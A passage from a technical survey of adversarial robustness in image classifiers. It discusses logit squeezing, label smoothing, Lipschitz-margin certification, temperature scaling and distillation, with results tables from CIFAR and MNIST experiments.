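The function resembles tanh but peaks at about 1.2 when z is about 2.4, then falls back towards 1. It has a matching low point on the negative side. The loss is therefore lowest when the correct class's pre-logit is about 2.4 and all the others are about −2.4. The trained networks came close to this, with the largest pre-logit staying near 2.4 in size whatever the value of γ. They also resisted PGD better than networks trained with logit squeezing.

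In another version, training could also adjust γ. Training increased γ because a larger γ lowers the loss, so the logits grew and the gain in robustness disappeared. Multiplying a finished network's logits by a larger γ would not have reduced its robustness, so the growing scale must have affected what the network learned.

The weights support this explanation, because limiting the logits during training changes them. For each convolutional layer, Kanai and colleagues computed an operator norm, which limits how much the layer can amplify the largest change in its input. The average was 19.6 in a network with ordinary logits, 11.2 with the new function at a fixed scale, and 20.1 with an adjustable scale. Smoothing and squeezing also lowered the average.

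To test whether those weights make the network robust, Kanai and colleagues used two attacks that need no gradients, SPSA and Square Attack, and a targeted version of Auto-PGD whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. The perturbation bound was 0.15 on MNIST and 8 colour levels on CIFAR-10. None of the networks in the table had adversarial training.

| Network and attack | No limit | Squeezing | Smoothing | Bounded function |
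|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network, SPSA | 53.5% | 60.8% | 67.4% | 68.4% |
| MNIST, smaller network, Square Attack | 51.5% | 53.0% | 64.0% | 59.4% |
| MNIST, smaller network, targeted Auto-PGD | 44.2% | 49.7% | 61.7% | 57.0% |
| MNIST, larger network, SPSA | 51.3% | 69.2% | 73.8% | 82.4% |
| MNIST, larger network, Square Attack | 35.6% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 56.1% |
| MNIST, larger network, targeted Auto-PGD | 27.7% | 39.8% | 37.9% | 38.6% |
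| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, SPSA | 0.3% | 23.5% | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, Square Attack | 0.3% | 20.1% | 27.6% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network, SPSA | 0.1% | 42.1% | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network, Square Attack | 0.2% | 30.2% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wide network, targeted Auto-PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

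Kanai and colleagues take the Square Attack results as evidence that limiting the logits does more than mask gradients. But the targeted attack reduced every network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero, so the different weights had made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

On MNIST, part of the gain survived the targeted attack. This is some of the better evidence that limiting logits can move the decision boundaries, though the bound was half the usual size. For each method, Kanai and colleagues trained one network at each of five strengths and chose the best separately for each attack. The network with no limit had no strength to tune, so some of its disadvantage may be luck.

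The operator norms do not explain the robustness either. An adversarially trained 18-layer network with ordinary logits had an average norm of 17.1 and kept 46.1% accuracy under the targeted attack. The network with the bounded function had a lower average norm, 11.2, but its accuracy fell to 0%. These norms also leave out batch normalisation, which rescales the values between layers and can undo a reduction in the weights.

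Two further checks are inconclusive. The new function's slope reverses beyond its peaks, which could misdirect an attack, so Kanai and colleagues replaced it with tanh when creating the adversarial examples. With standard training, this made the attack more successful only for perturbations above 10 colour levels, which rules out one cause of gradient masking but not the others. They also added random noise to eight pictures and found that the loss varied over a range of 9.38 with ordinary logits and 1.28 with the new function. But dividing a network's logits by ten generally shrinks this range too, so a small range does not prove that the network is less sensitive.

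Kanai and colleagues conclude from the tanh experiment that small logits are not sufficient for robustness, and write that it is "still an open question why small logits can improve robustness".

### From an estimate to a guarantee

The tanh networks also show a weakness in the ratio of logit gap to gradient gap. Suppose the pre-logits for cat and its closest rival are 3 and −3. With γ = 1, tanh turns them into 0.995 and −0.995, which shrinks the gap from 6 to 1.99. Because tanh is nearly flat at these values, the gradient gap shrinks much more, to about a hundredth of its former size. The ratio therefore becomes 34 times as large, although the predictions are the same for every picture. The ratio fails as an estimate because it assumes that the gradient at the original picture holds throughout the region around it.

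A guarantee requires a limit on sensitivity that holds everywhere, and a Lipschitz constant L provides one. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, measure a change δ to the picture by its length ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. They measure the change in the logits the same way and define L so that this change is at most L‖δ‖.

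Suppose that the change moves the correct class's logit by a and a rival's by b. The gap between them shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, while a² + b² cannot exceed L²‖δ‖². The sum |a| + |b| is largest when the two are equal, and it then comes to √2 · L‖δ‖. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < logit gap / (√2 · L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Dividing all the logits by ten divides both the gap and L by ten, so the radius stays the same.

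Certified radii are not directly comparable with the per-pixel bounds used so far. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels produces a change of length 1.74, far longer than most of the certified radii below. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, not that it is correct.

In practice, L is hard to find. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on L, but usually one that is far too high. For an ordinary MNIST network, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of only 0.012, although the smallest successful perturbations an attack found had a median length of 0.97. Multiplying across layers accounted for a factor of about 40 in this discrepancy.

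They therefore built the formula into training by adding √2 · cL, where c is the desired radius, to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss. The correct class's logit must then exceed every other class's original logit by at least that much for the picture to count as correctly classified. Enlarging all the logits tenfold also enlarges L and the required gap tenfold, so it no longer helps the network meet the requirement. On MNIST, this raised the median certified radius to 1.02, more than the median length of the changes that had caused the ordinary network to misclassify pictures.

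Tsuzuku and colleagues also compared their method on SVHN with two others that constrain the weights but do not require a wider logit gap. The table gives accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack at three limits on the length of the input change.

| Longest change allowed | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Parseval network | Spectral norm regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.38% | 98.31% | 98.30% | 98.27% |
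| 0.2 | 86.90% | 72.38% | 71.35% | 73.66% |
| 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.98% | 17.92% | 20.35% |
| 1.0 | 17.69% | 2.02% | 0.94% | 1.39% |

Parseval networks and spectral norm regularisation did about as well as weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Tsuzuku and colleagues' method did better. They say this is because it widens the logit gap and accounts for batch normalisation, which cancels the effect of the other two methods. The attack ran for 100 steps without restarts, so stronger attacks might lower all these figures. The certified radius was above 0.029 for more than half of the pictures, but 0.029 is much smaller than any of the changes tested.

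*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that cross-entropy, with or without label smoothing, encourages a gap between logits, but widening that gap does not necessarily increase the distance from a picture to the decision boundary.

### Networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant

Researchers can build a network in which L never exceeds 1, instead of estimating L after training. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) surveys ten years of such designs. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' individual constants, so keeping each of those at or below 1 is enough. For a linear layer, this means keeping the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input, at or below 1. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve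 lengths, and replace the usual activation function with one that sorts values in small groups. Transformers are harder to handle because the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Once L is fixed at 1, a logit gap guarantees a minimum level of robustness. For example, if the gap is 0.2, no input change shorter than 0.14 can flip the prediction. Brau and colleagues compare a network constrained in this way with an ordinary 56-layer network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, and a change of length 0.07 was enough to close it. The constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24, which implies a gap of only about 0.34. Its gap was a thirtieth as large, but an attacker needed a change more than three times as long to close it. Brau and colleagues conclude that a wide gap is not evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is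 known to be small.

A network with a fixed Lipschitz constant can still learn complicated boundaries. Béthune and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and it fitted 99.96% of the labels. The constraint does limit how confident the network can be, so the scale of the logits in the loss matters.

Béthune and colleagues control this scale by multiplying the logits by a temperature τ inside the loss. (In most other work, including temperature scaling, the temperature divides the logits.) When τ is small, even pictures with a large gap contribute to the loss, so training favours a large average gap. When τ is large, a small gap is enough to make the loss negligible, so training concentrates on the pictures the network still gets wrong. A constrained network, unlike an ordinary one, cannot make up for a small τ by enlarging its logits.

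The table gives their results for networks trained on all of CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the certificate covers the stated length. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, while accuracy under PGD is an upper limit.

| τ | No attack | Certified, 0.14 | PGD, 0.14 | Certified, 0.42 | PGD, 0.42 |
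|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 52.5% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 56.8% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 53.5% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 48.2% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 43.4% | 30.4% | 36.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 39.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

Reducing τ from 8 to 0.5 lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 18 points and raises certified accuracy at the larger radius from 2% to 30%. Accuracy under PGD changes much less and is highest at τ = 2. A lower τ therefore increases provable robustness, but part of the increase comes from tighter certificates. At τ = 8, the true robust accuracy at the larger radius could be between 2% and 39%. The PGD attack had only 12 steps, because Béthune and colleagues meant it as a check on the certificates.

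*LipSSD* (2026) applies the same control to a network that locates objects in images, and again a higher τ improves accuracy but reduces robustness. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses it to separate the effect of rescaling after training from that of a limit during training. It shows that dividing a trained network's logits by a temperature can improve calibration but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

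Chiron and colleagues also trained networks with different Lipschitz constants and found the best calibration at about 32. When they instead multiplied the logits of a finished network with constant 1, the best multiplier was about 1.85. It should have been about 32 if limiting the constant during training only changed the scale. They attribute the mismatch mainly to the lower accuracy of the network with constant 1. The limit had changed what the network learned as well as the scale of its outputs, as supporters of small logits argue, but it applied to the sensitivity of the logits, not to their size.

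### Temperature in ordinary networks

Without a Lipschitz constraint, temperature can produce very misleading results. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained networks with their logits divided by a temperature, then attacked the networks at temperature 1 with a perturbation bound of 8 colour levels. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10.

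| Network | Training temperature | No attack | 20-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 94.26% | 0% | 19.19% |
| ResNet-50 | 10 | 95.41% | 0.56% | 39.79% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 94.92% | 93.04% | 36.13% |
| Vision transformer | 1 | 98.29% | 0% | 31.69% |
| Vision transformer | 10 | 98.06% | 89.07% | 31.89% |
| Vision transformer | 50 | 98.22% | 97.75% | 39.52% |

Raising the transformer's temperature from 1 to 10 increased its accuracy under PGD from zero to 89% but hardly changed its accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The Carlini–Wagner figures are also too high. That attack left the ordinary ResNet-50 with 19% accuracy, even though PGD found an adversarial example for every image within the same bound.

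Xuan and colleagues explain the PGD results by the arrangement of the classes. At a high temperature, all the wrong classes end up about equally far from the image, so none is an obvious target for an untargeted attack. They also argue that attacking at temperature 1 keeps the gradients from shrinking. But a network can compensate for having its logits divided during training by learning larger ones, and at temperature 1 these can make the gradient vanish, as in defensive distillation. That would explain why PGD lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at temperature 50 by less than two points. Attacking at the training temperature would be a fairer test.

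Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not withstand targeted attacks. They left out two of the attacks in AutoAttack, including the one based on the ratio of logit differences, because these in effect choose a target class. This narrows their claim a great deal, since a real attacker can also choose a target. When they used a high temperature of 70 in adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2%, but they reported no other attack, so masking could explain this gain as well.

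*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) reports that higher training temperatures generally make text classifiers more robust. Its experiments used a fixed temperature of 10 for consistency and simplicity. An improvement from higher temperature counts as robustness only if it remains after the temperature correction that Raina and colleagues used.

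## What the logits of adversarially trained networks contain

Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks that defeat networks trained with label smoothing or logit squeezing, so examining the logits of adversarially trained networks is another way to test the three views. If small logits are necessary for robustness, all adversarially trained networks should have them. If small logits are sufficient, any network that learns to produce logits of the same sizes should be robust.

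### Lower maxima and smaller gaps

Seguin and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three with each training method. Adversarial training used ten PGD steps and a perturbation bound of 8 colour levels. They measured robust accuracy with two attacks from AutoAttack. The first was Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy. The second, run on the images that the first failed to fool, was Auto-PGD on the ratio of logit differences, which does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a few networks, they checked that the full AutoAttack gave similar results.

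| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 0.0% | 76.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, epoch 40 | 74.0% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 19.3% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and training lasted 200 epochs.

With standard training on CIFAR-10, the maximum logits were spread almost symmetrically around a high average. Adversarial training made the average much lower and skewed the distribution, so that most images had a low maximum logit and a few had a high one. The gaps between the two largest logits were then most often close to zero and seldom exceeded 5. Shafahi and colleagues had already observed the smaller logits and gaps. Label smoothing pushes every image toward the same gap, so it does not reproduce this skewed pattern even when it matches the average.

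Robust networks are often less confident than ordinary ones. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with networks of the same architectures that had no adversarial training. The robust networks consistently gave their wrong predictions lower probabilities, even on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error was 0.19 for the robust networks and 0.67 for the others. Only the direction of this difference is informative, because the second figure cannot be an ordinary expected calibration error: a network that gets 95% of pictures right can overstate its accuracy by at most 0.05.

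Some of these networks are exceptions to the link between confidence and robustness. Two architectures had unusually low confidence with and without adversarial training. One normalises its features and last-layer weights, and the other combines three networks. Neither was robust without adversarial training, so low confidence is not sufficient for robustness. It may not be necessary either, because one robust network with learnable activation functions stayed highly confident in its correct predictions, even on altered pictures. Confidence depends on the gaps between logits, so these cases are evidence about those gaps and not about the maximum logit or the norm of the logits.

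### Larger gaps on the more robust pictures

Adversarially trained networks have smaller logit gaps than standard ones, but within a single adversarially trained network, images with larger gaps are more robust. Seguin and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose steadily with the gap on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They still consider small gaps necessary for the network as a whole to be robust. The gap distributions alone do not establish this, because the ratio of logit gap to input sensitivity can explain both observations. Adversarial training reduces sensitivity proportionally more than it reduces the gaps, which raises the ratio. Within one network, if sensitivity varies little between images, the gap determines which images are robust.

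Small logit gaps do not seem to be what makes adversarial training work, because shrinking them further did not reliably improve robustness. Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, examined several variants of adversarial training that concentrate on images near the decision boundary. With plain adversarial training, the gaps on CIFAR-10 training images formed two groups, one near zero and one at larger values. The variants left only the group near zero. Most of them did better than plain adversarial training under PGD, but not under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, a variant that gives more weight to images that PGD can flip in fewer steps, kept 37.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 48.0% for plain adversarial training.

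Kanai and colleagues then tried to widen the gaps with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Applying it to every picture nearly doubled the gaps, but applying it only to the 40% of pictures with the smallest gaps worked best, raising accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points to 49.4%. The gradients did not grow along with the gaps, so the ratio of gap to gradient improved. The gain is small, but together with the ten-point loss for GAIRAT it is hard to reconcile with the idea that small gaps cause robustness.

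### A mathematical model of the gaps

Seguin and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for small gaps. Their model keeps the largest logit of each training picture and sets the others to values at which the cross-entropy is approximately stationary, meaning that tiny changes to them leave it the same. It then replaces the network with an almost linear map from pictures to these logits and calculates the effect of a one-step attack. Leaving out one term, the result for correctly classified pictures is

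loss of gap ≈ (1 − e) · A · G² + e · B · H²

where e is the share of training pictures that the network misclassifies, G is the typical gap on the pictures it gets right, and H is the typical gap on those it gets wrong. A and B are positive and depend on the pictures and the size of the attack. The omitted term also vanishes when e or H is zero.

According to this formula, a network that fits its training data perfectly with large gaps should be fragile. Mistakes with small gaps should protect a network, because they lower the first term and add little to the second. The loss depends on the gaps across the whole training set, not on the gap of the attacked picture. Under the formula, large gaps can therefore make a network more vulnerable overall while the pictures with the largest gaps remain the hardest to flip, as in the experiments.

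However, the formula's squared dependence on logit size cannot hold in general. When all of a trained network's logits are doubled, a given change to a picture closes the gap by twice as much, whereas the formula predicts four times as much. The model also implies that the largest logit exceeds about 3.5 on misclassified pictures, and Seguin and colleagues point out that the average largest logit in their robust networks was close to this value. The match may be a coincidence, since 3.5 is only a lower limit and applies only to misclassified pictures.

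### Large logits late in training

The adversarially trained networks' maximum logits and gaps on training images began to grow some time after epoch 100, when Seguin and colleagues lowered the learning rate. These values eventually resembled those of standard networks. The gaps on test images stayed small and skewed. Robust accuracy on test images remained high, although adversarially trained networks overfit in this phase.

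*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves that the adversarial training loss, like ordinary cross-entropy, has no minimum at finite logits, which helps to explain this growth. A robust network can still have large logits on the training images it has learned. Small logits on test images may simply mean that the network is less certain about them.

### Robustness learned from outputs alone

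Distillation lets researchers study a robust network's outputs separately from the training that produced them. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) used only unaltered images to train students to reproduce the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer teacher had 44.5% accuracy, a student with the same architecture had 40.1%, and a smaller student had 38.2%. Students of a teacher with standard training had 0%. Since none of the students trained on adversarial examples, the robust teacher's outputs must have contained the information they needed to become robust.

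A robust teacher does not always produce a robust student. A wider teacher with 45.8% robust accuracy produced a student with 5.5%, and on CIFAR-100 a teacher with 28.4% produced a student with 1.3%. One reason may be how long the teacher was trained. In Seguin and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher from epoch 20 reached nearly 40% robust accuracy, while students of a teacher from epoch 200 had 0%, although that teacher was still robust.

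Late teachers may fail because their logit gaps on training pictures, the only outputs students see, have become too large. That would be evidence that small gaps matter. But a late teacher also makes fewer mistakes on the training pictures, so its outputs may contain less information about which other classes a picture resembles. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to change that information while keeping logit sizes fixed.

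### Rearranging the teacher's logits

Seguin and colleagues used a teacher from epoch 40 and gave each CIFAR-10 training image one fixed set of target logits. They trained a student to match the logits directly, which transferred more robustness than matching probabilities. They then rearranged the targets in three ways and trained a new student on each version.

| Target logits | No attack | Attacked |
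|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Largest kept in place, other nine shuffled | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Robust teacher's values in a standard network's class order | 87.9% | 0.00% |

In the first rearrangement, if the teacher's logits for the cat photograph were 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest, the 5 would stay with cat but the 3 might move to ship. The maximum, norm, range and gap between the top two logits would stay the same, and only the information about the other classes would be lost. This rearrangement cut robust accuracy by more than half. Keeping the top three logits in place preserved almost 80% of the intact student's robust accuracy, and keeping the top seven preserved about 99%.

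The remaining 13.3% could have come from either the teacher's confidence about each picture or its mistakes, since the student could still learn both from the largest logit. The teacher misclassified 19.6% of the training pictures. If it mistakes a cat for a dog, the student can learn from the largest logit that this cat resembles a dog. To separate the two explanations, Seguin and colleagues swapped the logits of the predicted and correct classes wherever the teacher was wrong. Robust accuracy fell to 0.1%, so learning how confident to be about each picture was not enough to make the student robust.

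The last rearrangement combined two teachers. For each picture, it assigned the robust teacher's largest logit to the class the standard network ranked first, the second-largest to the class it ranked second, and so on. The targets kept the same ten numbers as the intact ones and ranked the classes sensibly, but the student was not robust on any test picture. If small logits were enough for robustness, or even small logits distributed across the pictures as in a robust network, this student should have been about as robust as the one trained on intact targets.

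The comparison does not show which part of the class information was missing. A standard network classifies most training images correctly, so adopting its class order also removes most of the robust teacher's mistakes. Training a student on targets with the mistakes corrected but the other classes left in place would help separate the effect of correcting mistakes from the effect of reordering the other classes.

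Standard and robust networks also differ in which pictures they classify most confidently. Seguin and colleagues ranked the test pictures in each class by confidence. Between a standard and a robust network, 11.8% of pictures changed rank by more than half the length of the list, compared with about 1.1% between two robust networks. Robust networks were most confident about objects on plain backgrounds. Pictures with similar logits in a robust network also tended to look alike in colour and shape, whereas in a standard network they mostly shared only their class.

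Seguin and colleagues conclude that a simple penalty on the logits is unlikely to produce a robust network. Their experiments support this only indirectly. The experiments used one architecture and small images, and the distillation tests covered only CIFAR-10. The students also had to copy a specific set of logits for each image, whereas a network trained with a logit penalty can learn its own. The target logits had the right sizes, but the students' logits on test images may have differed. The experiments therefore rule out copying the sizes as a route to robustness, but they do not directly test logit squeezing or label smoothing.

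### Where a teacher is uncertain

More recent work also suggests that it matters which pictures get small gaps. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, studied student networks that train on adversarial examples while learning from a robust teacher. They first trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10, ten with each of six methods. All 60 failed on the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training pictures. Larger networks could learn many of these pictures.

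Lee and Chung argue that a teacher harms a student by being confident about images that the student cannot learn robustly. To match the teacher, the student memorises irrelevant details, which an attacker can then exploit. They prove this for a simplified two-layer network, where the good and bad teachers are both confident about the learnable images and differ only on the others.

In Lee and Chung's experiments, one teacher's predictions on the unlearnable pictures had an average entropy of 0.06, which is close to certainty, and another's had 1.88, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten classes. Students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack across five distillation methods, and students of the uncertain one averaged 50.6%. The two teachers differed in other ways, so Lee and Chung also varied the share of unlearnable pictures in the training set from 0% to 20%. As the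 share grew, students of the confident teacher became less robust, while those of the uncertain teacher stayed about the same. Network size does not seem to explain why some teachers fail, since *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent trend across teacher architectures.

### When the gap tracks the distance to the boundary

In a robust network, a small logit gap can warn that an image is easy to attack. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if, of any two images, the one with the larger logit gap is also farther from the decision boundary, where distance is the size of the smallest change that flips the prediction. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for any bound on the size of an attacker's change, some cut-off on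 the gap separates the images whose predictions the attacker can flip from the rest.

Real networks have the property only to a degree. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the distances for 10,000 test pictures in 32 adversarially trained networks, using an attack that looks for the smallest successful change. They calculated the Kendall correlation between gap and distance, which is 1 if the two rank every pair of pictures the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. For a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, it was 0.75, which means that the rankings agree on about seven pairs in eight. When the detector caught 95% of the vulnerable pictures for that network, it also flagged 23% of the robust ones.

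The two exceptions, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43, were trained with methods that try to increase the distance to the boundary directly. One was among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison, with 63.9% accuracy under attack, whereas a CIFAR-100 network with a correlation of 0.83 had only 19.0%. How well the gap ranks pictures therefore does not indicate how robust the network is. Ngnawé and colleagues also trained a small network that used the features in the second-to-last layer to predict the distance. This raised the two correlations to 0.57 and 0.62, so the features contained information about the distance that the gap did not.

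Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the logit gap tracks the distance to the decision boundary when the network stretches distances by about the same factor around every picture. In the ratio view, this means sensitivity is nearly constant. A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this, because it sets only an upper limit on sensitivity. If the gap can close at a rate of at most 1, one picture could have a gap of 1.5 at a distance of 2, and another a gap of 1 at a distance of 5. The second picture would be harder to flip despite its smaller gap.

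*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports a related result for 84 trained networks, 48 convolutional and 36 transformers. Predictions flipped under perturbation mostly for pictures with small gaps. In the convolutional networks, how far the logits moved was almost unrelated to the gap, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Using the gap, it was possible to certify 23.2% of pictures while limiting the probability that a picture was certified and still flipped to 5%. This guarantee concerns how often predictions flip and does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst possible change.

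## Whether limiting logits adds robustness to adversarial training

Limiting the logits might help a network that already trains on adversarial examples, even though copying the sizes of a robust network's logits does not make a network robust. Gradient masking is less of a worry in this setting, because most of the robustness comes from adversarial training and survives strong attacks. Only the additional gain from limiting the logits is in doubt. Summers and Dinneen measured a gain of about two percentage points with logit squeezing, but they used an attack of only ten steps.

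### Smoothing on top of adversarial training

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, measured the effect of label smoothing under stronger attacks. They trained an 18-layer network and a wide 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with perturbations bounded by 8 colour levels, and kept the checkpoint of each network that was most robust to PGD. They tested the networks with PGD, AutoAttack and RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class.

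| α | 18 layers: PGD | AutoAttack | RayS | Wide: PGD | AutoAttack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.58% | 48.51% | 53.34% | 56.60% | 52.19% | 60.07% |
| 0.1 | 54.04% | 48.76% | 53.71% | 56.88% | 52.74% | 59.99% |
| 0.2 | 54.22% | 49.20% | 53.66% | 57.31% | 53.00% | 60.28% |
| 0.3 | 54.34% | 49.24% | 53.59% | 57.55% | 52.70% | 61.00% |
| 0.4 | 54.13% | 48.83% | 53.40% | 57.63% | 52.71% | 60.64% |

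The best smoothing strengths raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.7 to 0.8 points and hardly change accuracy on unaltered images. Stronger smoothing gives a smaller gain. In the wide network, accuracy under PGD keeps rising up to a strength of 0.4, but accuracy under AutoAttack peaks at 0.2, so choosing the strength by PGD alone would have led to too much smoothing. This agrees with Ma and colleagues, who found no benefit at a strength of 0.5 once they used their two-stage attack.

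Part of the gain may still come from gradient masking. With 1,000 PGD steps and ten restarts, smoothing raised the 18-layer network's accuracy under attack by up to 0.7 points when the attack used the cross-entropy loss, but by no more than 0.35 when it used the logit gap. With a smoothing strength of 0.4, the network did slightly worse against the logit-gap attack than it did without smoothing. But under RayS, the smoothed networks were also a little more robust in seven of eight comparisons, so a small real gain seems likely. Pang and colleagues attribute it to better-calibrated confidence, and they advise careful testing because smoothing can mask gradients.

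Other training settings matter much more. Increasing weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 raised the wide network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 52.2%. The benefit of smoothing also depended on those settings. In a larger network with a smoother activation function, a smoothing strength of 0.1 changed accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.64% to 53.66%, and a strength of 0.2 lowered it to 53.39%.

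One reason for the small effect may be that adversarial training has already narrowed the gaps between logits, leaving little for label smoothing to reduce. In Seguin and colleagues' networks, these gaps seldom exceeded 5 on test images, close to the target of 4.5 set by label smoothing at 0.1.

### Robust overfitting

On training pictures, however, the gaps do become large late in adversarial training, while the network gets worse at resisting attacks on new pictures. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described this decline, now called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on adversarial versions of the training pictures but raises it on adversarial versions of the test pictures. This happens relatively little in standard training.

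The simplest remedy is to stop training early. In one CIFAR-10 experiment that limited the overall length of the change to each image, stopping early cut the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4%. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped at the right time, matched later, more elaborate methods that had been reported to improve on it. Any method that softens the targets therefore has to beat an early-stopped network to show that it adds robustness, as smoothing did in the experiments of Pang and colleagues.

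*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes overfitting in adversarial training to inaccurate labels. This is an alternative to the more obvious explanation, the ever wider logit gaps that one-hot targets encourage. Suppose PGD alters the cat photograph so that it looks slightly more like a dog. Adversarial training still gives it the original's label, "certainly a cat". The label no longer matches the picture, and a network that trains for long enough memorises the mismatch. Replacing the labels with corrected probabilities from a model greatly reduced the overfitting.

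The two explanations lead to different remedies. If wide gaps between logits cause the problem, spreading some probability evenly over the wrong classes should be enough. If mismatched labels cause it, the target should depend on the picture, giving dog more probability than frog when the picture looks more like a dog.

### Targets that depend on the picture

Several groups have taken softened targets from another network. Chen and colleagues (2021), for example, used a robust network trained in advance. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, instead use a network whose weights are a running average of those of the network being trained. They divide the averaged network's logits by a temperature, apply softmax and mix the result with the one-hot label. On CIFAR-10, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, while the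 averaged network's share of the target grows from 70% to 95%. When the averaged network misclassifies an example, the method reduces its share so that the correct class has the highest probability in the target.

Suppose the averaged network again gives the cat photograph logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Late in training, the target is then about 52% for cat, 17% for dog and 4% for each other class. Label smoothing with the same 52% for cat would give every wrong class, including dog, about 5%.

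The table shows the accuracy of 18-layer networks under AutoAttack, at the best epoch and at the end of training. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and method | One-hot, best | One-hot, final | Softened, best | Softened, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 48.81% | 43.19% | 50.38% | 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% | 48.17% | 51.02% | 50.40% |
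| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 24.95% | 19.66% | 26.87% | 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% | 23.78% | 26.42% | 25.15% |
| TinyImageNet, PGD training | 18.06% | 15.86% | 19.46% | 18.83% |
| TinyImageNet, TRADES | 17.35% | 16.40% | 19.17% | 18.86% |

Softened targets added 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best epoch. With PGD training, they roughly halved the decline after that epoch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and nearly removed it on TinyImageNet. Masking is an unlikely explanation, because running PGD for more than 16 steps barely lowered accuracy further.

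On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network, the gain of 1.6 points is about twice what Pang and colleagues got from uniform smoothing with a similar baseline. This favours targets that depend on the picture, but the two studies trained for different lengths of time, and Wu and colleagues used much softer targets than mild smoothing produces. Weight averaging may also contribute. With one-hot labels, using the averaged network in place of the trained one raised accuracy from 48.8% to 49.9%. When Wu and colleagues combined weight averaging with a method that perturbs the weights during training, softened targets added only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 but 1.1 on CIFAR-100.

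### Finite gaps from a teacher

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* states the contrast between the targets mathematically. Its student network trains on adversarial examples but tries to match the probabilities that a robust teacher gives to the unaltered pictures. The student's loss is then lowest when its gap between any two classes i and j is

best gap = log(teacher's probability of i / teacher's probability of j)

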